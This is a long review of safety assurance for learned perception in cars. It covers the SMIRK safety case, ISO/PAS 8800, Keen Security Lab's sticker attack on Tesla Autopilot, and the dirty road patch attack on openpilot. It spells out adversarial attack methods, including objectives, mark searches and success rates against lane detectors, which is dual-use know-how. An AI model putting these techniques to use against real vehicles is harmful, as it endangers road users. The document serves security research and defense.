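- The images are sufficient. The evidence includes automated checks of distances, positions, box sizes and colors.
- The trained model meets the requirements. The evidence is the independent verification.

The other branch concerns deployment and uses the simulated drives, a log of known errors, and the monitor, which protects against inputs the developers did not anticipate.

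This structure lets a critic see which evidence supports which claim. For instance, a flaw in the images also weakens the verification claim, since the verification set came from the same simulator. But Borg and colleagues found that building the safety case took considerable work, even for one pedestrian on an empty road. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) adds that engineers have to fill in the AMLAS templates by hand, which may not scale to large systems with several learned components.

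### Where the argument is weak

SMIRK was verified against a looser limit than its written requirement. The requirement is that in 99% of five-image sequences, SMIRK misses a pedestrian in no more than one image, so at most 1% of sequences may have more misses. The verification allowed 3%. With the monitor on, the result was 2.3%, which passes the test but does not meet the requirement.

The monitor also did more harm than the overall averages show. On the verification images within 80 m, it removed 307 false positives but added 2,762 missed pedestrians, about nine for each false positive removed. All the added misses were within 50 m, where the car has the least time to recover.

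Most of them involved one figure, the construction worker, whose misses rose from 54 to 2,600 when the team switched on the monitor. Misses of the woman rose only from 74 to 87. Each figure appeared in the same scenarios, so about a third of the nearby images should show the worker. On that assumption, SMIRK missed him in 8% to 9% of images within 50 m, above the 7% limit. Borg and colleagues don't report this rate. They identify children as the most difficult group and show that the results for children pass.

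The cause may be his clothing, since the autoencoder had trained on people in casual and business clothes. Whatever the cause, the result conflicts with the requirement to recognize pedestrians regardless of appearance. The permanent rejection rule makes this more serious, because a single bad frame can disable braking for that person. The simulated drives didn't reveal the problem because SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in each, before a later frame could cause a rejection.

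The thresholds have little connection to crash risk. The 93% comes from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance, and others were adapted from earlier research. The team checked that they were workable for SMIRK but did not derive them from an acceptable number of deaths or needless stops. A system could therefore meet every threshold without anyone knowing whether it makes a car safer.

Borg and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated images are another weakness. The scenes hardly vary apart from moving clouds, and they contain only scripted objects. The car stood still while the simulator recorded the training and verification images. Plain shapes are a poor substitute for the mailboxes, deer and road signs that might cause ghost braking on a real road. The radar data were simplified too, with one signature for all pedestrians and another for all shapes. The team states that nobody should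 use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

Unknown scenarios are even harder to address in a simulator. The settings for pedestrian scenarios allow 2,430 combinations, and the team selected 25 so that every pair of settings occurred at least once. This efficiently finds faults that depend on two factors, such as a fast car and a distant child, but it can't find a hazard that involves a factor missing from the settings, such as a pedestrian carrying a large box. The evidence is therefore much stronger for known hazards than for unknown ones.

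Even for the known conditions, the number of drives is small. SMIRK braked in all 50 pedestrian runs, including the versions with random changes. If these runs were a random sample, they would show with 95% confidence only that SMIRK fails to brake in fewer than about 6% of such runs.

The safety case does not cover deliberate attacks. SOTIF includes foreseeable misuse but excludes attacks, so Borg and colleagues gave security a low priority and left adversarial attacks to future work. The monitor, which flags images that differ from the training data, does not fill this gap, because an attacker who knows how it works could design a change that it accepts. An attacker could also exploit the monitor itself, since making a real pedestrian look unfamiliar would be enough to prevent braking.

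### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

When Borg and colleagues wrote their argument, ISO had no published document on AI safety in road vehicles. ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a type of document that requires less consensus than a full international standard.

ISO/PAS 8800 applies to AI in the safety-related electronics of mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. It extends ISO 26262 to malfunctions of AI systems and ISO 21448 to their functional insufficiencies. It covers more than perception, including, for example, an engine controller that uses AI. It focuses on machine learning but, according to ISO, does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks.

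The specification also sets no detailed requirements for reaching an acceptable risk. ISO explains that the uses of AI are too varied, and the technology is changing too quickly, for such requirements. The specification instead gives principles that each project can use to build its own assurance argument, the part of a safety case that links claims to evidence. An annex contains an example for an AI system.

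Four parts bear directly on the problems in SMIRK and in the older standards.

Safety properties describe what a model must do beyond being accurate on average. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) lists the model-related properties: robustness, generalization, reliability, predictability, bias and fairness. The monitor failed to generalize to the construction worker, whom it handled much worse than the people in its training images.

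A data lifecycle makes the images part of the safety process. Engineers analyze how a dataset could contribute to a hazard, write requirements for the dataset, and then design, build, verify, validate and maintain it. The lifecycle fills the gap that Salay and colleagues found in ISO 26262. In a safety analysis of SMIRK's dataset, engineers might have asked whether three clothed figures were enough to define a normal pedestrian.

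Architectural and development measures, such as SMIRK's monitor, reduce the effect of errors that training doesn't remove. The headings of the August 2024 ISO draft include redundancy, out-of-distribution data, gradual changes in the data after release, robust learning, and estimates of a model's uncertainty.

Evidence must also remain valid after the car goes on sale. The specification covers field data, periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument, and model retraining and re-approval. SMIRK's argument has no comparable evidence because the system has never been in use.

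ISO/PAS 8800 leaves the choice of thresholds largely to others. Hazard analysis is outside its scope, and *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes the standard for assuming that engineers have already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 don't provide this conversion for Level 3 systems. SMIRK has the same gap at a lower level of automation, since nothing links its 7% limit on misses to a tolerable number of crashes.

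### Applications and revision

Few applications of ISO/PAS 8800 have been published so far, and most are partial. ISO's own example is an annex to ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification for automated driving that followed in 2025. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 to software that estimates a battery's remaining charge. This is a much simpler case than perception because the system has no complex sensors and the study did not need to apply ISO 21448.

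Abbaspour and colleagues, who work for the chipmaker Qualcomm, apply the specification to the perception software of a Level 2 system. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) shows how a run-time monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs could support the specification's clauses on monitoring, risk control and human oversight. None of these is a complete, public safety case for the camera perception in a car on sale.

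*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) builds part of a safety argument for a newer kind of AI, a large language model, in a vehicle where a slow response could delay steering. It concludes that the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 are incomplete for such models.

ISO lists the specification as "to be revised", so a new edition should follow. Under ISO's rules, a publicly available specification lasts three years and can be renewed once, after which ISO must convert it into another type of document or withdraw it.

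### Robustness to crafted inputs

Robustness is the property in ISO/PAS 8800 most closely related to adversarial attacks. Pavlitska and colleagues report that the specification recommends redundancy, robustness testing and data augmentation (adding altered copies of images to the training set). No heading in the specification's table of contents mentions attacks or security.

Robustness to ordinary disturbances, such as rain or sensor noise, depends on how often a change δ makes the output f(x + δ) wrong, whereas robustness to an attack depends on whether any permitted δ can make it wrong. Suppose one variation in a million causes an error. A test of 10,000 random variations would find no errors 99% of the time, but an attacker who can calculate which pixels matter may find one quickly. Testing with random noise and simulated weather is therefore good evidence of safety in bad conditions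 but poor evidence of security.

Pavlitska and colleagues deal with this by analyzing the same weakness twice, for vehicles at Level 3 and above. Their safety analysis, which follows ISO 26262, treats a crafted input as a cause of dangerous misclassification. Their security analysis, which follows the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434, considers an attacker who places a crafted object in the scene. Based on expert judgment rather than tests, they rate the feasibility as medium, because the attacker needs physical access, and the overall risk as high.

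The approach requires safety and security engineers to share one description of the system, but neither SOTIF nor SMIRK's argument provides one that covers attacks. ANSI/UL 4600, an American safety standard, is more explicit about attacks. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, it identifies adversarial vulnerability as a problem of neural networks and requires rigorous justification of safety claims. But it is written for vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it does not cover the driver-assistance systems in most cars on sale.

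## Keen Security Lab's test of Tesla lane recognition, 2019

In March 2019, Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent, reported that a few stickers on the road had led a Tesla Model S into the oncoming lane. *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) appears to be the first published security test of learned lane recognition in a production car. Sato and colleagues, who attacked openpilot a year later, knew of no earlier adversarial attack on a production lane-centering system.

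The lab tested a Model S 75 with Autopilot hardware 2.5 and software version 2018.6.1. Two years later, members of the lab and university researchers described the lane experiments in more detail in *Too Good to Be Safe* (Jing, Tang et al., 2021), which used the same car model and software version.

### Steering, wipers and lanes

One of the three findings in the 2019 report does not involve perception. The lab broke into the Autopilot computer over a wireless connection, altered the program that sends steering commands, and steered the car with a game controller. The controller worked without limits when the car was parked or in cruise control at high speed. Tesla replied that it had fixed the main vulnerability with updates in 2017 and 2018, before it received the report.

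The attacks on the wipers and on lane recognition work through the camera, so an attacker doesn't need to break into the victim's car. But the lab needed full access to its own car to feed images to the networks and read their outputs.

Tesla's automatic wipers rely on a neural network that takes images of the windshield from a wide-angle camera and outputs a rain score between 0 and 1. The team didn't know the network's weights, so it used a search program that repeatedly altered an image, favoring changes that raised the score. The program raised one image's score from 0.01 to 0.82 with changes a person could hardly see.

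Because nobody can alter single pixels in front of a moving car, the team displayed patterns on a television, and a texture resembling water or stone started the wipers. Tesla objected that drivers would not face a television directly in front of the windshield, and that the result was not a safety or security issue. Needless wiping is a minor harm, but the experiment showed that outsiders could fool a commercial network in a car without knowing its weights. The lab used a similar search in its lane-recognition tests.

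### Hiding a real line

This car recognized lanes with one large network that also handled other tasks. The network produced a map of 640 by 416 points, each with an estimated likelihood of lying on a lane line. Later steps filtered out false detections, joined the remaining points into lines and passed the lines to the program that controls the car.

The team first tried to stop the network from detecting a real lane line. Heavy digital noise over the left line removed it from the network's output, but weaker noise left the output almost unchanged. On a real road, patches around the left line removed it from the car's display. The team judged that a driver would notice even the smallest patches that worked, and concluded that the network was robust in ordinary weather.

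This was a model-level result, since the report doesn't describe the car leaving its lane. The 2021 slides by Jing and colleagues still list erasing an existing lane line as future work.

### Creating a false line

Adding a line was much easier. When the team drew three tiny squares on a camera image, the network detected a lane line with high confidence. The team then put small stickers on the ground at an intersection, where the painted lines stop, and drove through with Autosteer on.

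Jing and colleagues recorded what the car detected during such a run. Before the intersection, it correctly identified the road's center line as the left edge of its lane. As it entered the intersection, it detected the stickers as a line and began to swerve left along them. The center line on the far side was now to the car's right, and the software accepted it as the right edge of the lane. The car ended up 5.1 m to the left of its proper path and kept driving on the wrong side of the road, guided by the real center line rather than the stickers.

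The car was traveling at about 40 km/h and nobody touched the controls. Unlike the hidden-line test, this attack succeeded at the system level. But Jing and colleagues don't report how many runs they made or how many succeeded, so the test shows that the attack can work, but not how reliably.

### Searching for the least visible mark

Placing stickers by trial and error would have been slow, so Jing and colleagues automated the search. They gave each possible mark a score:

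score = strength of the false line ÷ visibility of the mark

The strength is the sum of the network's output values along the false line. The visibility is the brightness the mark adds to the image, summed over all its pixels. A mark half as bright that produces an equally strong false line scores twice as high.

The search adjusted the mark's size, position and brightness together. In one comparison, it took 87 tries to find a mark that scored 450. Starting with a large mark and reducing one dimension at a time took 1,262 tries and produced a mark that scored only 369. An attacker with access to the same model of car could therefore do the digital part of the work quickly.

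The search succeeded on all five camera images tested, including ones of a dim underground garage and dirty ground. The best marks were long and narrow and raised the brightness by only 7 to 28 levels on a scale of 255. On real ground, the car detected the false line in both bright and dark conditions. Detection was stronger when the stickers ran straight ahead than when the team turned them by 15° or 30°.

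The evidence that drivers would overlook the marks is weaker. The visibility formula measures brightness and area, not what people notice, and the team reports no test with human observers. On the road, the team used white stickers because it couldn't reproduce a precise brightness. The stickers stood out more from the pavement than the faint digital marks did, although they were only a small fraction of the width of a painted line.

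### Too sensitive to be safe

Jing and colleagues argue that the car followed the stickers because its lane detector was too sensitive, rather than poor at finding lanes. In its 2019 report, the lab suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many broken and partly covered lines to help it cope with real roads, which might explain the sensitivity.

Such training would teach the network to treat a few bright fragments as a lane line. A short strip of white tape can look much like the remains of a worn line, and the network won't learn to reject it unless the training images also include similar marks labelled as background. Emergency braking involves the same trade-off between missed and false detections. Making a detector more sensitive to faint paint could help at a faded line like the one in Mountain View, but it would also increase the range of marks an attacker could use to fool it.

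In the two lane experiments, the lab found it hard to hide a real line and easy to create a false one, which fits this explanation. But the lab never saw Tesla's training images, and neither study compared networks trained with and without worn lines. Another possible explanation is that the stickers were at an intersection with no real line nearby, so even a less sensitive detector might have followed them.

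In a 2022 work-in-progress paper, *WIP*, Sato and Chen compared four publicly available lane detectors. They drew a line on the road in simulations based on 20 recorded highway drives, trying to pull the car left and then right in each. An attack succeeded if the car moved more than 0.735 m in the intended direction within 2.5 seconds. They also counted how often the simulated car strayed that far from the human driver's path without an attack.

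| Type of detector | Accuracy on a standard test | Strayed without an attack | Drawn-line attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation (labels every pixel) | 96.5% | 30% | 58% |
| Row-wise (finds one point per line in each image row) | 95.9% | 25% | 83% |
| Anchor (adjusts preset lines) | 95.6% | 20% | 90% |
| Curve-fitting | 88.6% | 5% | 30% |

The least accurate detector was the hardest to fool, which fits the over-sensitivity argument. But the most accurate one, the segmentation detector, was the second hardest to fool, so good lane detection doesn't always make a detector easier to fool. Tesla's Model S also used a segmentation network. If the result carries over to that network, some other designs would have been easier to fool than Tesla's.

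The comparison is limited because the models came from academic research and were trained on public images, so they may behave differently from Tesla's. The segmentation detector's 58% is also less impressive given that it failed 30% of the time without an attack. The curve-fitting detector was less robust than it appears in the table. If a large enough movement in either direction counts as a success, lines designed for the anchor detector fooled it in 90% of cases, while lines designed for the curve-fitting detector itself did so in only 48%. Its low rate is therefore partly due to the search failing to find its weaknesses.

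Jing and colleagues suggest several defenses but didn't test any of them. Software could reject lines much thinner than real ones or lanes that turn too sharply, and its training could include images of stickers labelled as false lines. The software could also check for oncoming traffic or use satellite positioning to tell which side of the road the car is on. Checking line width might also reject the worn lines that the sensitive detector was supposed to find, but checking the direction of traffic wouldn't depend on how the paint looks.

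### "Not a real-world concern"

Tencent Keen Security Lab published Tesla's replies alongside its findings. Tesla said that the researchers had used the stickers to change the car's surroundings and that this was "not a real-world concern", because a driver can easily override Autopilot with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be ready to do so. The report did not qualify for an award under Tesla's bug bounty program, according to FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road*, although Tesla praised the lab's skill and effort. Pandaily's *Tencent Keen Security Lab Proves Tesla Autopilot Can be Tricked* (2019) reported that Elon Musk also publicly commended the work.

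Tesla's reply did not dispute that the car mistook stickers for a lane line and followed them. After receiving the later study, Tesla confirmed to Jing and colleagues that the attack could change the car's behavior with Autosteer on. It repeated that drivers must pay full attention and mentioned no plan to fix the perception error, although it had patched the vulnerability in the car's computer.

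Enrique Dans, a professor at IE Business School in Spain, defended Tesla's view. He told FreightWaves that the stickers were closer to a booby trap than a software bug, and that it would be extremely difficult to set a limit for such interference. The stickers are dangerous only because the car's software can misidentify them as a lane, which a human driver would not do. Someone who wants to cause a crash could more simply put an obstacle on the road, but a driver can see an obstacle.

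Tesla's argument also depends on drivers paying attention, and evidence from crashes suggests that many don't. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) analyzed crashes in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit something in its path. In 59 of the 109 crashes with enough data, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. Among 135 incidents with records of the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before the crash or not at all, though they had satisfied Tesla's checks on driver engagement. These figures cover only crashes, so they don't show how often drivers intervened successfully. But the stickers would give a driver less warning than those hazards did, since the first clear sign of trouble may be the car's own turn.

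Overriding Autopilot was also harder than Tesla suggested. NHTSA found that, unlike the competing systems it tested, Autopilot resisted when drivers tried to adjust the steering, and that Autosteer switched off when they did. The agency thought this design could discourage drivers from taking part in driving.

*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes having the means to take over from being able to do so in time. Supervising a car for long periods makes people less aware of the road, and regaining that awareness takes time. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) examines steering failures that came without warning. Drivers' response times varied with the severity of the failure and with how mentally occupied they were, and the team's model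 predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures. Steering by a false lane line is this kind of silent failure, because nothing triggers a warning when the system accepts the line as real.

Jing and colleagues go further and argue that even a driver who noticed the stickers might not have time to react. They calculate that the car moved 5.1 m sideways in 0.918 seconds, less than the 1.20 to 1.35 seconds that drivers need to respond to an unexpected event. They don't show the calculation, and the result is implausible. Starting from straight-ahead travel, the car would need a sideways acceleration of

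a = 2 × 5.1 ÷ 0.918² ≈ 12 m/s²

This is more than ordinary tires can provide even on dry pavement. The figure does match the time a car takes to travel 10.2 m at 40 km/h, but the car would move 5.1 m sideways over that distance only if it were already pointing 30° off course. At a firm sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², the movement would take about 1.8 seconds. An alert driver who reacted in 1.3 seconds would then have only half a second left, and might limit the error. The test therefore doesn't show whether attention is enough. Sato and colleagues later defined a successful attack partly as one that takes effect before the driver can react.

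### Roads where Autosteer was not meant to be used

Another objection, from Sato and colleagues, is that the false lane appeared on a road without lane lines, which is outside the operational design domain of lane centering. A system designed to follow lane lines has no correct line to find there, so the experiment provides little evidence of what would happen in a properly marked lane. The digital tests have the same limit, since the system originally detected no lane line in any of the five images on the side where Jing and colleagues added one.

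Tesla's instructions support the objection. In the *Autosteer* section of the Model S owner's manual from that period, Tesla restricts the function to highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver and tells drivers not to use it on city streets.

But the car didn't enforce that restriction. According to Tesla's *Restricted Roads*, from an undated edition of the manual, Autosteer stayed available on residential and undivided roads but limited the car to 5 mph above the detected speed limit, or to 45 mph if it detected no limit. The test speed of 40 km/h (25 mph) was well below that. Drivers could therefore use Autosteer through an ordinary intersection despite the manual's advice, so the stickers exposed a real hazard there. An attacker would face a harder task on a highway with intact lane lines, because the car would have to follow the false line instead of the real ones.

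## The dirty road patch attack on openpilot, 2021

Sato and colleagues designed an attack to make openpilot steer out of its lane on a road with intact markings clearly visible to the camera. They presented it at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2021. Most of their tests used openpilot 0.7.0, from December 2019, which still steered by detected lane lines.

The attack uses a road patch that looks like an ordinary repair with dirt or white stains. An algorithm computes the stain pattern. The patch reproduces any lane line it covers, so a driver sees the same lane as before.

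### The edge of the lane in 2.5 seconds

A Level 2 system relies on its driver to catch errors. For an attack to count as a success, Sato and colleagues therefore required the car to reach the edge of its lane before an attentive driver could react. The distance it must move sideways from the center is

deviation = (lane width − car width) ÷ 2

"Dirty Road Can Attack" calculates how far a centered car can drift before it touches the lane line, using the width of a Toyota RAV4 with its mirrors, about 2.13 m. The distance is 0.735 m in a 3.6 m highway lane and 0.285 m in a 2.7 m lane on a local road. A car that has drifted this far hasn't necessarily hit anything.

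The 2.5-second limit comes from a California handbook for commercial drivers, which allows 1.75 seconds to perceive a hazard and 0.75 to 1 second to act. British guidance and the US National Safety Council use 3 seconds. The team chose the lowest figure to avoid exaggerating the attack.

These figures describe a driver reaching for the brake, and it is debatable whether they apply to steering. Sato and colleagues argue that they do, because the hands of a driver whose car is steering itself are as passive as the foot of a driver who isn't braking. They expect real drivers to be slower still. In a simulator study they cite, 40% of drivers failed to avoid a crash that came 6.2 seconds after Autopilot stopped working. But a driver holding the wheel can feel it turn and can resist the movement. Becker and colleagues cited evidence that distracted drivers began to steer about 0.7 seconds after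 a warning. An attack that takes two seconds would therefore meet the criterion and still leave some drivers time to correct it.

### How small errors accumulate

openpilot's steering cap limits the effect of a single fooled frame to 1.25° of steering, or at most 0.3 mm of sideways drift at 45 mph. At 20 frames a second, a car that drifted only that much per frame would need about two minutes to leave a highway lane.

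But the effect grows much faster than that, because each bad frame adds to a steering angle that is already wrong. While the angle increases steadily, sideways acceleration grows in proportion to time, sideways speed to its square and sideways distance to its cube. For small angles, and ignoring tire slip, the distance is roughly

y = v² × ω × t³ ÷ (6 × r × L)

Here v is the car's speed, ω is how fast the steering wheel turns, r is the ratio between the angles of the steering wheel and the front wheels, and L is the distance between the axles. The cap of 0.25° per 10 milliseconds allows 25° (0.44 radians) a second. With r = 15 and L = 2.7 m, plausible values for a compact SUV, a car at 45 mph drifts 0.1 mm in the first 0.05 seconds but 0.53 m in 0.9 seconds. It drifts the 0.285 m needed on a local road in about 0.73 seconds. The cap therefore can't stop a series of errors in the same direction.

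Producing such a series is hard because the car moves in response to the attack. Once it starts to turn left, the patch appears further to the right in the image and at a different angle. Stains computed for the original view may no longer have the intended effect.

Sato and colleagues dealt with this by simulating the car's movement while they computed the stains. They started from one ordinary recording of the road. They used a motion model that simplifies the car to one front and one rear wheel to calculate where each steering command would have taken it. Software then shifted and rotated the next recorded frame to show the road from that position, and openpilot processed the altered frame to produce the next steering command. The edges of a shifted frame are incomplete, but openpilot's network uses only a cropped area near the center, which stays intact.

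The search also needed a suitable goal. Attacks on sign recognition can lower the probability of the correct label, but a lane detector outputs the shapes of lines. The steering angle would be a natural target, except that openpilot's controller doesn't provide a usable gradient, meaning a calculation of how each pixel affects the angle. The team instead targeted the path midway between the two detected lines:

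total bend = Σ (slope of the path), summed over all points and all frames

They called this a lane-bending objective. The search adjusts the stains to maximize the total in one direction, left or right. One patch has to work in every frame, so a pattern that works very well at first but fails half a second later scores poorly.

Other rules kept the patch inconspicuous. The stains could only brighten the gray surface and had to stay darker than the lane lines. In the main tests, they could cover at most half of the patch. The objective also penalized more visible stains.

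### Eighty simulated attacks on recorded roads

For their main test, Sato and colleagues selected 40 ten-second clips from drives between San Jose and San Francisco, half on highways and half on local roads. They attacked each clip twice, once to steer the car left and once to steer it right, for 80 scenarios. They added the patches to the images digitally and used the motion model to calculate the car's path.

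| Visibility of the stains | Average change in pixel value | Attacks that succeeded | Average time to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.8% | 97.5% | 0.903 s |
| Medium | 3.3% | 100% | 0.887 s |
| High | 7.1% | 100% | 0.886 s |

The averages cover only successful attacks, but just two of the 240 attempts failed. The times are close to the fastest the steering cap permits, so the network must have erred in the same direction in nearly every frame.

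The car started each run 7 m from the patch. A driver could see the patch from farther away and might take over if it looked dangerous. To test this, the team showed 100 online participants still images from the driver's seat, taken from 3 seconds to 1 second before the car would leave its lane. At 2.5 seconds, fewer than 15% said they would take over for stains of low or medium visibility, about the same share as for a plain patch. At 1 second, the share was below 25% even for the most visible stains.

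The survey is reasonable evidence that people don't recognize such a patch as a threat, but weaker evidence of what they would do in a car, because they were judging pictures of one local road. It also excluded anyone who would have taken over on the unaltered road, and couldn't test how quickly a driver corrects the steering once the car begins to turn.

The team compared the patch with two simpler attacks over the same area of road. For the first, they used the same lane-bending objective but optimized the stains for random shifts and angles of a single frame, without simulating the car's response. For the second, they tried every straight white line that would fit, at 20 cm intervals, and kept the best. The table gives each attack's success rate across the scenarios.

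| Length of the altered area | Dirty road patch | Single-frame patch | Drawn line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 66.3% | 0% | 2.5% |
| 18 m | 82.5% | 8.8% | 13.8% |
| 24 m | 90.8% | 21.3% | 31.3% |
| 36 m | 100% | 50% | 53.8% |

The single-frame results show how much the motion model contributed to the attack. The drawn-line results support the team's objection to Keen Security Lab's test, in which stickers less than 5 m long misled a Tesla where there were no lane lines. When real lane lines were present, even a 12 m painted line almost never worked as an attack.

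The table also shows that reliable success required a patch 5.4 m wide and up to 36 m long, or nearly 200 square meters. Covering about half of that area, in separate pieces, still gave 93.8% success but raised the average time to 1.28 seconds. With 40% of the area covered, success fell to 76.3% and the time rose to 1.63 seconds.

Small differences in the car's approach mattered less. At least 88% of attacks succeeded from 27 starting positions, including some near the edges of the lane. 95% succeeded when the car's position differed by an average of 1 m from the motion model's prediction.

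### A paper road and a simulated crash

Digital images leave out the effects of printing, lighting and the camera's optics. To include these effects, Sato and colleagues printed a stretch of highway and a patch on paper at 1:12 scale and pointed openpilot's camera device at them. Openpilot computed a steering angle of 0.9° to the right without the patch and 24.5° to the left with it, close to the 23.4° predicted from the digital images.

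The steering command stayed between 20° and 25° to the left under 12 lighting conditions, and between 23° and 26° from 45 camera positions. But the brightest light measured 1,210 lux, typical of a cloudy midday, while bright sunlight is around 111,000 lux. The camera also stood still, so the experiment tested how the network responded to a printed patch but not how errors accumulate while driving. The printed patch represented a full-size patch only 12 m long, and a third of the digital attacks had failed at that length.

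The next tests used a driving simulator with more realistic vehicle physics. On a highway at 65 mph, a 70 m long patch caused the car to steer into a concrete barrier on its left after an average of 0.97 seconds. On a local road at 45 mph, it caused the car to steer into an oncoming truck after an average of 1.36 seconds. The attack succeeded in every run, from 18 starting positions in each scenario. Without the patch, the car's average maximum deviation was no more than 0.018 m.

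The simulator didn't include emergency braking or collision warnings. It was therefore unclear whether a real car's other safety functions would have intervened.

### Ten collisions that no safety function prevented

The team installed openpilot in a 2019 Toyota Camry to test those functions. openpilot provided lane centering, lane-departure warning and adaptive cruise control, while Toyota's factory system provided forward-collision warning and automatic emergency braking. The team drove on a dead-end road with cardboard boxes just outside the lane.

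The researchers tested the attack without a patch on the road, by modifying openpilot to replace the lane detector's output with a sequence of false lanes saved from the simulated attack. At about 28 mph, the minimum speed for engaging openpilot, the Camry hit the boxes in all ten trials, five times with its front and five times with its side. It never touched them in ten trials without the false lanes.

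Each function failed to help for its own reason.

- Lane-departure warning used the same false lanes as the steering. According to those lanes the car was well positioned, so the function gave no warning.
- Forward-collision warning sounded in five trials, on average 0.46 seconds before impact. The car travels less than 6 m in that time, and a warning can't stop it without the driver.
- Automatic emergency braking never activated. Sato and colleagues attribute this to Toyota's cautious design, since the owner's manual states that the brakes engage only when a collision is extremely likely.

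The position of the boxes probably contributed too. They weren't in the car's path until it swerved, so the braking system had little time to confirm the danger. Even if the brakes had engaged at the average moment of warning and slowed the car at 8 m/s², it would still have hit the boxes at about 18 mph. In the five side collisions, there may never have been an obstacle directly ahead.

Despite these results, emergency braking might still help against a steering attack. Cardboard doesn't look like a vehicle and reflects radar weakly, so Toyota's system might have responded sooner to a parked truck. Ten trials are also too few to be sure, since a system that could prevent a quarter of such collisions would still fail in all ten about 6% of the time.

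The failure of the lane-departure warning is the most general of the three findings, because any warning that uses the same lane detector as the steering will share that detector's errors, whatever their cause. A driver who sees two separate functions on the dashboard might reasonably assume that one checks the other.

### No test from patch to crash

None of the experiments combined a full-size patch, a moving camera and a real car.

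| Experiment | Patch | Camera images | Car's movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded roads | Digital | Recorded, then shifted by software | Simple motion model |
| Miniature road | Printed on paper | Real, but from a stationary camera | None |
| Simulator | Digital | Simulated | Simulated physics |
| Toyota Camry | None | Real, but false lanes replaced the detector's output | Real |

Sato and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run the full attack on a real road. Doing so at 28 mph or more would have endangered the public, and they had no access to a private test track. Their separate results are consistent with each other, so a real attack is plausible, but its success rate on the road is unknown. Dust, wear, puddles and direct sunlight could all lower it.

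The attack also requires white-box knowledge. When the team tried patches computed for one version of openpilot on two others, 63% succeeded on average. That is a high transfer rate, but all three networks came from the same company. No other production system had public code, so the researchers could not tell whether the attack would work on a Tesla or a Cadillac.

Traffic also limits the attack. The study assumed a car traveling at the speed limit with at least 5 to 9 seconds of clear road ahead. In denser traffic, the vehicle in front would hide much of the patch.

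### Five filters and a better second opinion

The simplest defense is to clean up each image before the network processes it. Sato and colleagues tested five such filters: JPEG compression, fewer brightness levels, random noise, blurring, and an autoencoder like the one in SMIRK, used here to rebuild the image. At settings that did not impair normal driving in any scenario, 99% to 100% of attacks still succeeded. Stronger settings stopped more attacks but also made the car leave its lane on clean roads.

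Such filters mainly target changes too fine for people to see, but the stains on the patch are large and visible. Like lane paint, they are pale marks on gray asphalt, so a filter strong enough to erase them would probably damage the lane lines too. The team didn't test adversarial training, in which developers add attacked images to the training set.

Another approach is to check the camera's lane against an independent source. Lidar can detect lane markings because paint reflects laser light differently from asphalt. Sato and colleagues noted that Level 2 cars generally lacked lidar, which typically cost at least $4,000. They considered detailed maps more practical, although these need to be kept up to date. Position errors could also cause false alarms, because an uncertainty of half a meter in the car's position is too large to confirm a lane shift of 0.3 m. Comparing the shape of the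 road might be easier. If the map has a straight road and the camera detects a sharp left bend, a small position error can't explain the difference.

A car could also make better use of the network's uncertainty. Hengyi Liang, Ruochen Jiao and colleagues, including Sato and Chen, examined this in a 2021 work-in-progress paper, *End-to-End Analysis of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering Systems*. openpilot's network gave each lane line a confidence score and separately predicted a driving path. The planner combined the lane lines with the predicted path, relying more on the path when confidence in the lines was low.

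In the simulator, the network's confidence in both lane lines fell sharply as the car approached the patch, before the car began to drift. The planner then gave more weight to the predicted path, but that path also bent toward the opposite lane. It failed as a fallback because the same network produced it from the same image as the lane lines.

Liang and colleagues suggest treating the drop in confidence as an alarm. The car could then rely more on other sensors or on recent frames in which confidence was high. This would require few resources, but it has been tested only in preliminary simulations. Confidence may also fall at an ordinary worn line, which would cause false alarms. An attacker who knew about the alarm could look for stains that keep confidence high.

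### Thirteen companies informed

The researchers informed 13 companies that develop lane-centering systems. Ten replied and began investigations, according to UC Irvine's *Computer Science Team Presents Research*. The university's announcement doesn't name the companies or describe their findings, so the replies don't show whether any company fixed its system. Tesla's answer to Keen Security Lab, by contrast, was public and specific enough for outsiders to dispute.

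UC Irvine also reported that the team had suggested short-term mitigations and started a project to design a defense against the patch.

### Why benchmark accuracy is a poor guide

A company seeking a more robust lane detector might begin with published accuracy scores. The usual benchmark, from a 2017 TuSimple competition, counts a detected point as correct if it is within 20 pixels of the true line, and accuracy is the share of correct points.

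Sato and Chen (2021), in *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, explain why benchmark accuracy doesn't predict how a car will drive. Suppose a detector places both lane lines 25 pixels to the left of the real ones but parallel to them. Its accuracy is zero because every point is wrong, yet the car keeps driving along the road, somewhat off center. If another detector places 80% of the points correctly but then shows the lines bending sharply left, it scores 80%, and the car may steer out of its lane. The benchmark also gives distant points the same weight as near ones, which matter more for steering, and doesn't distinguish the car's own lane from neighboring lanes.

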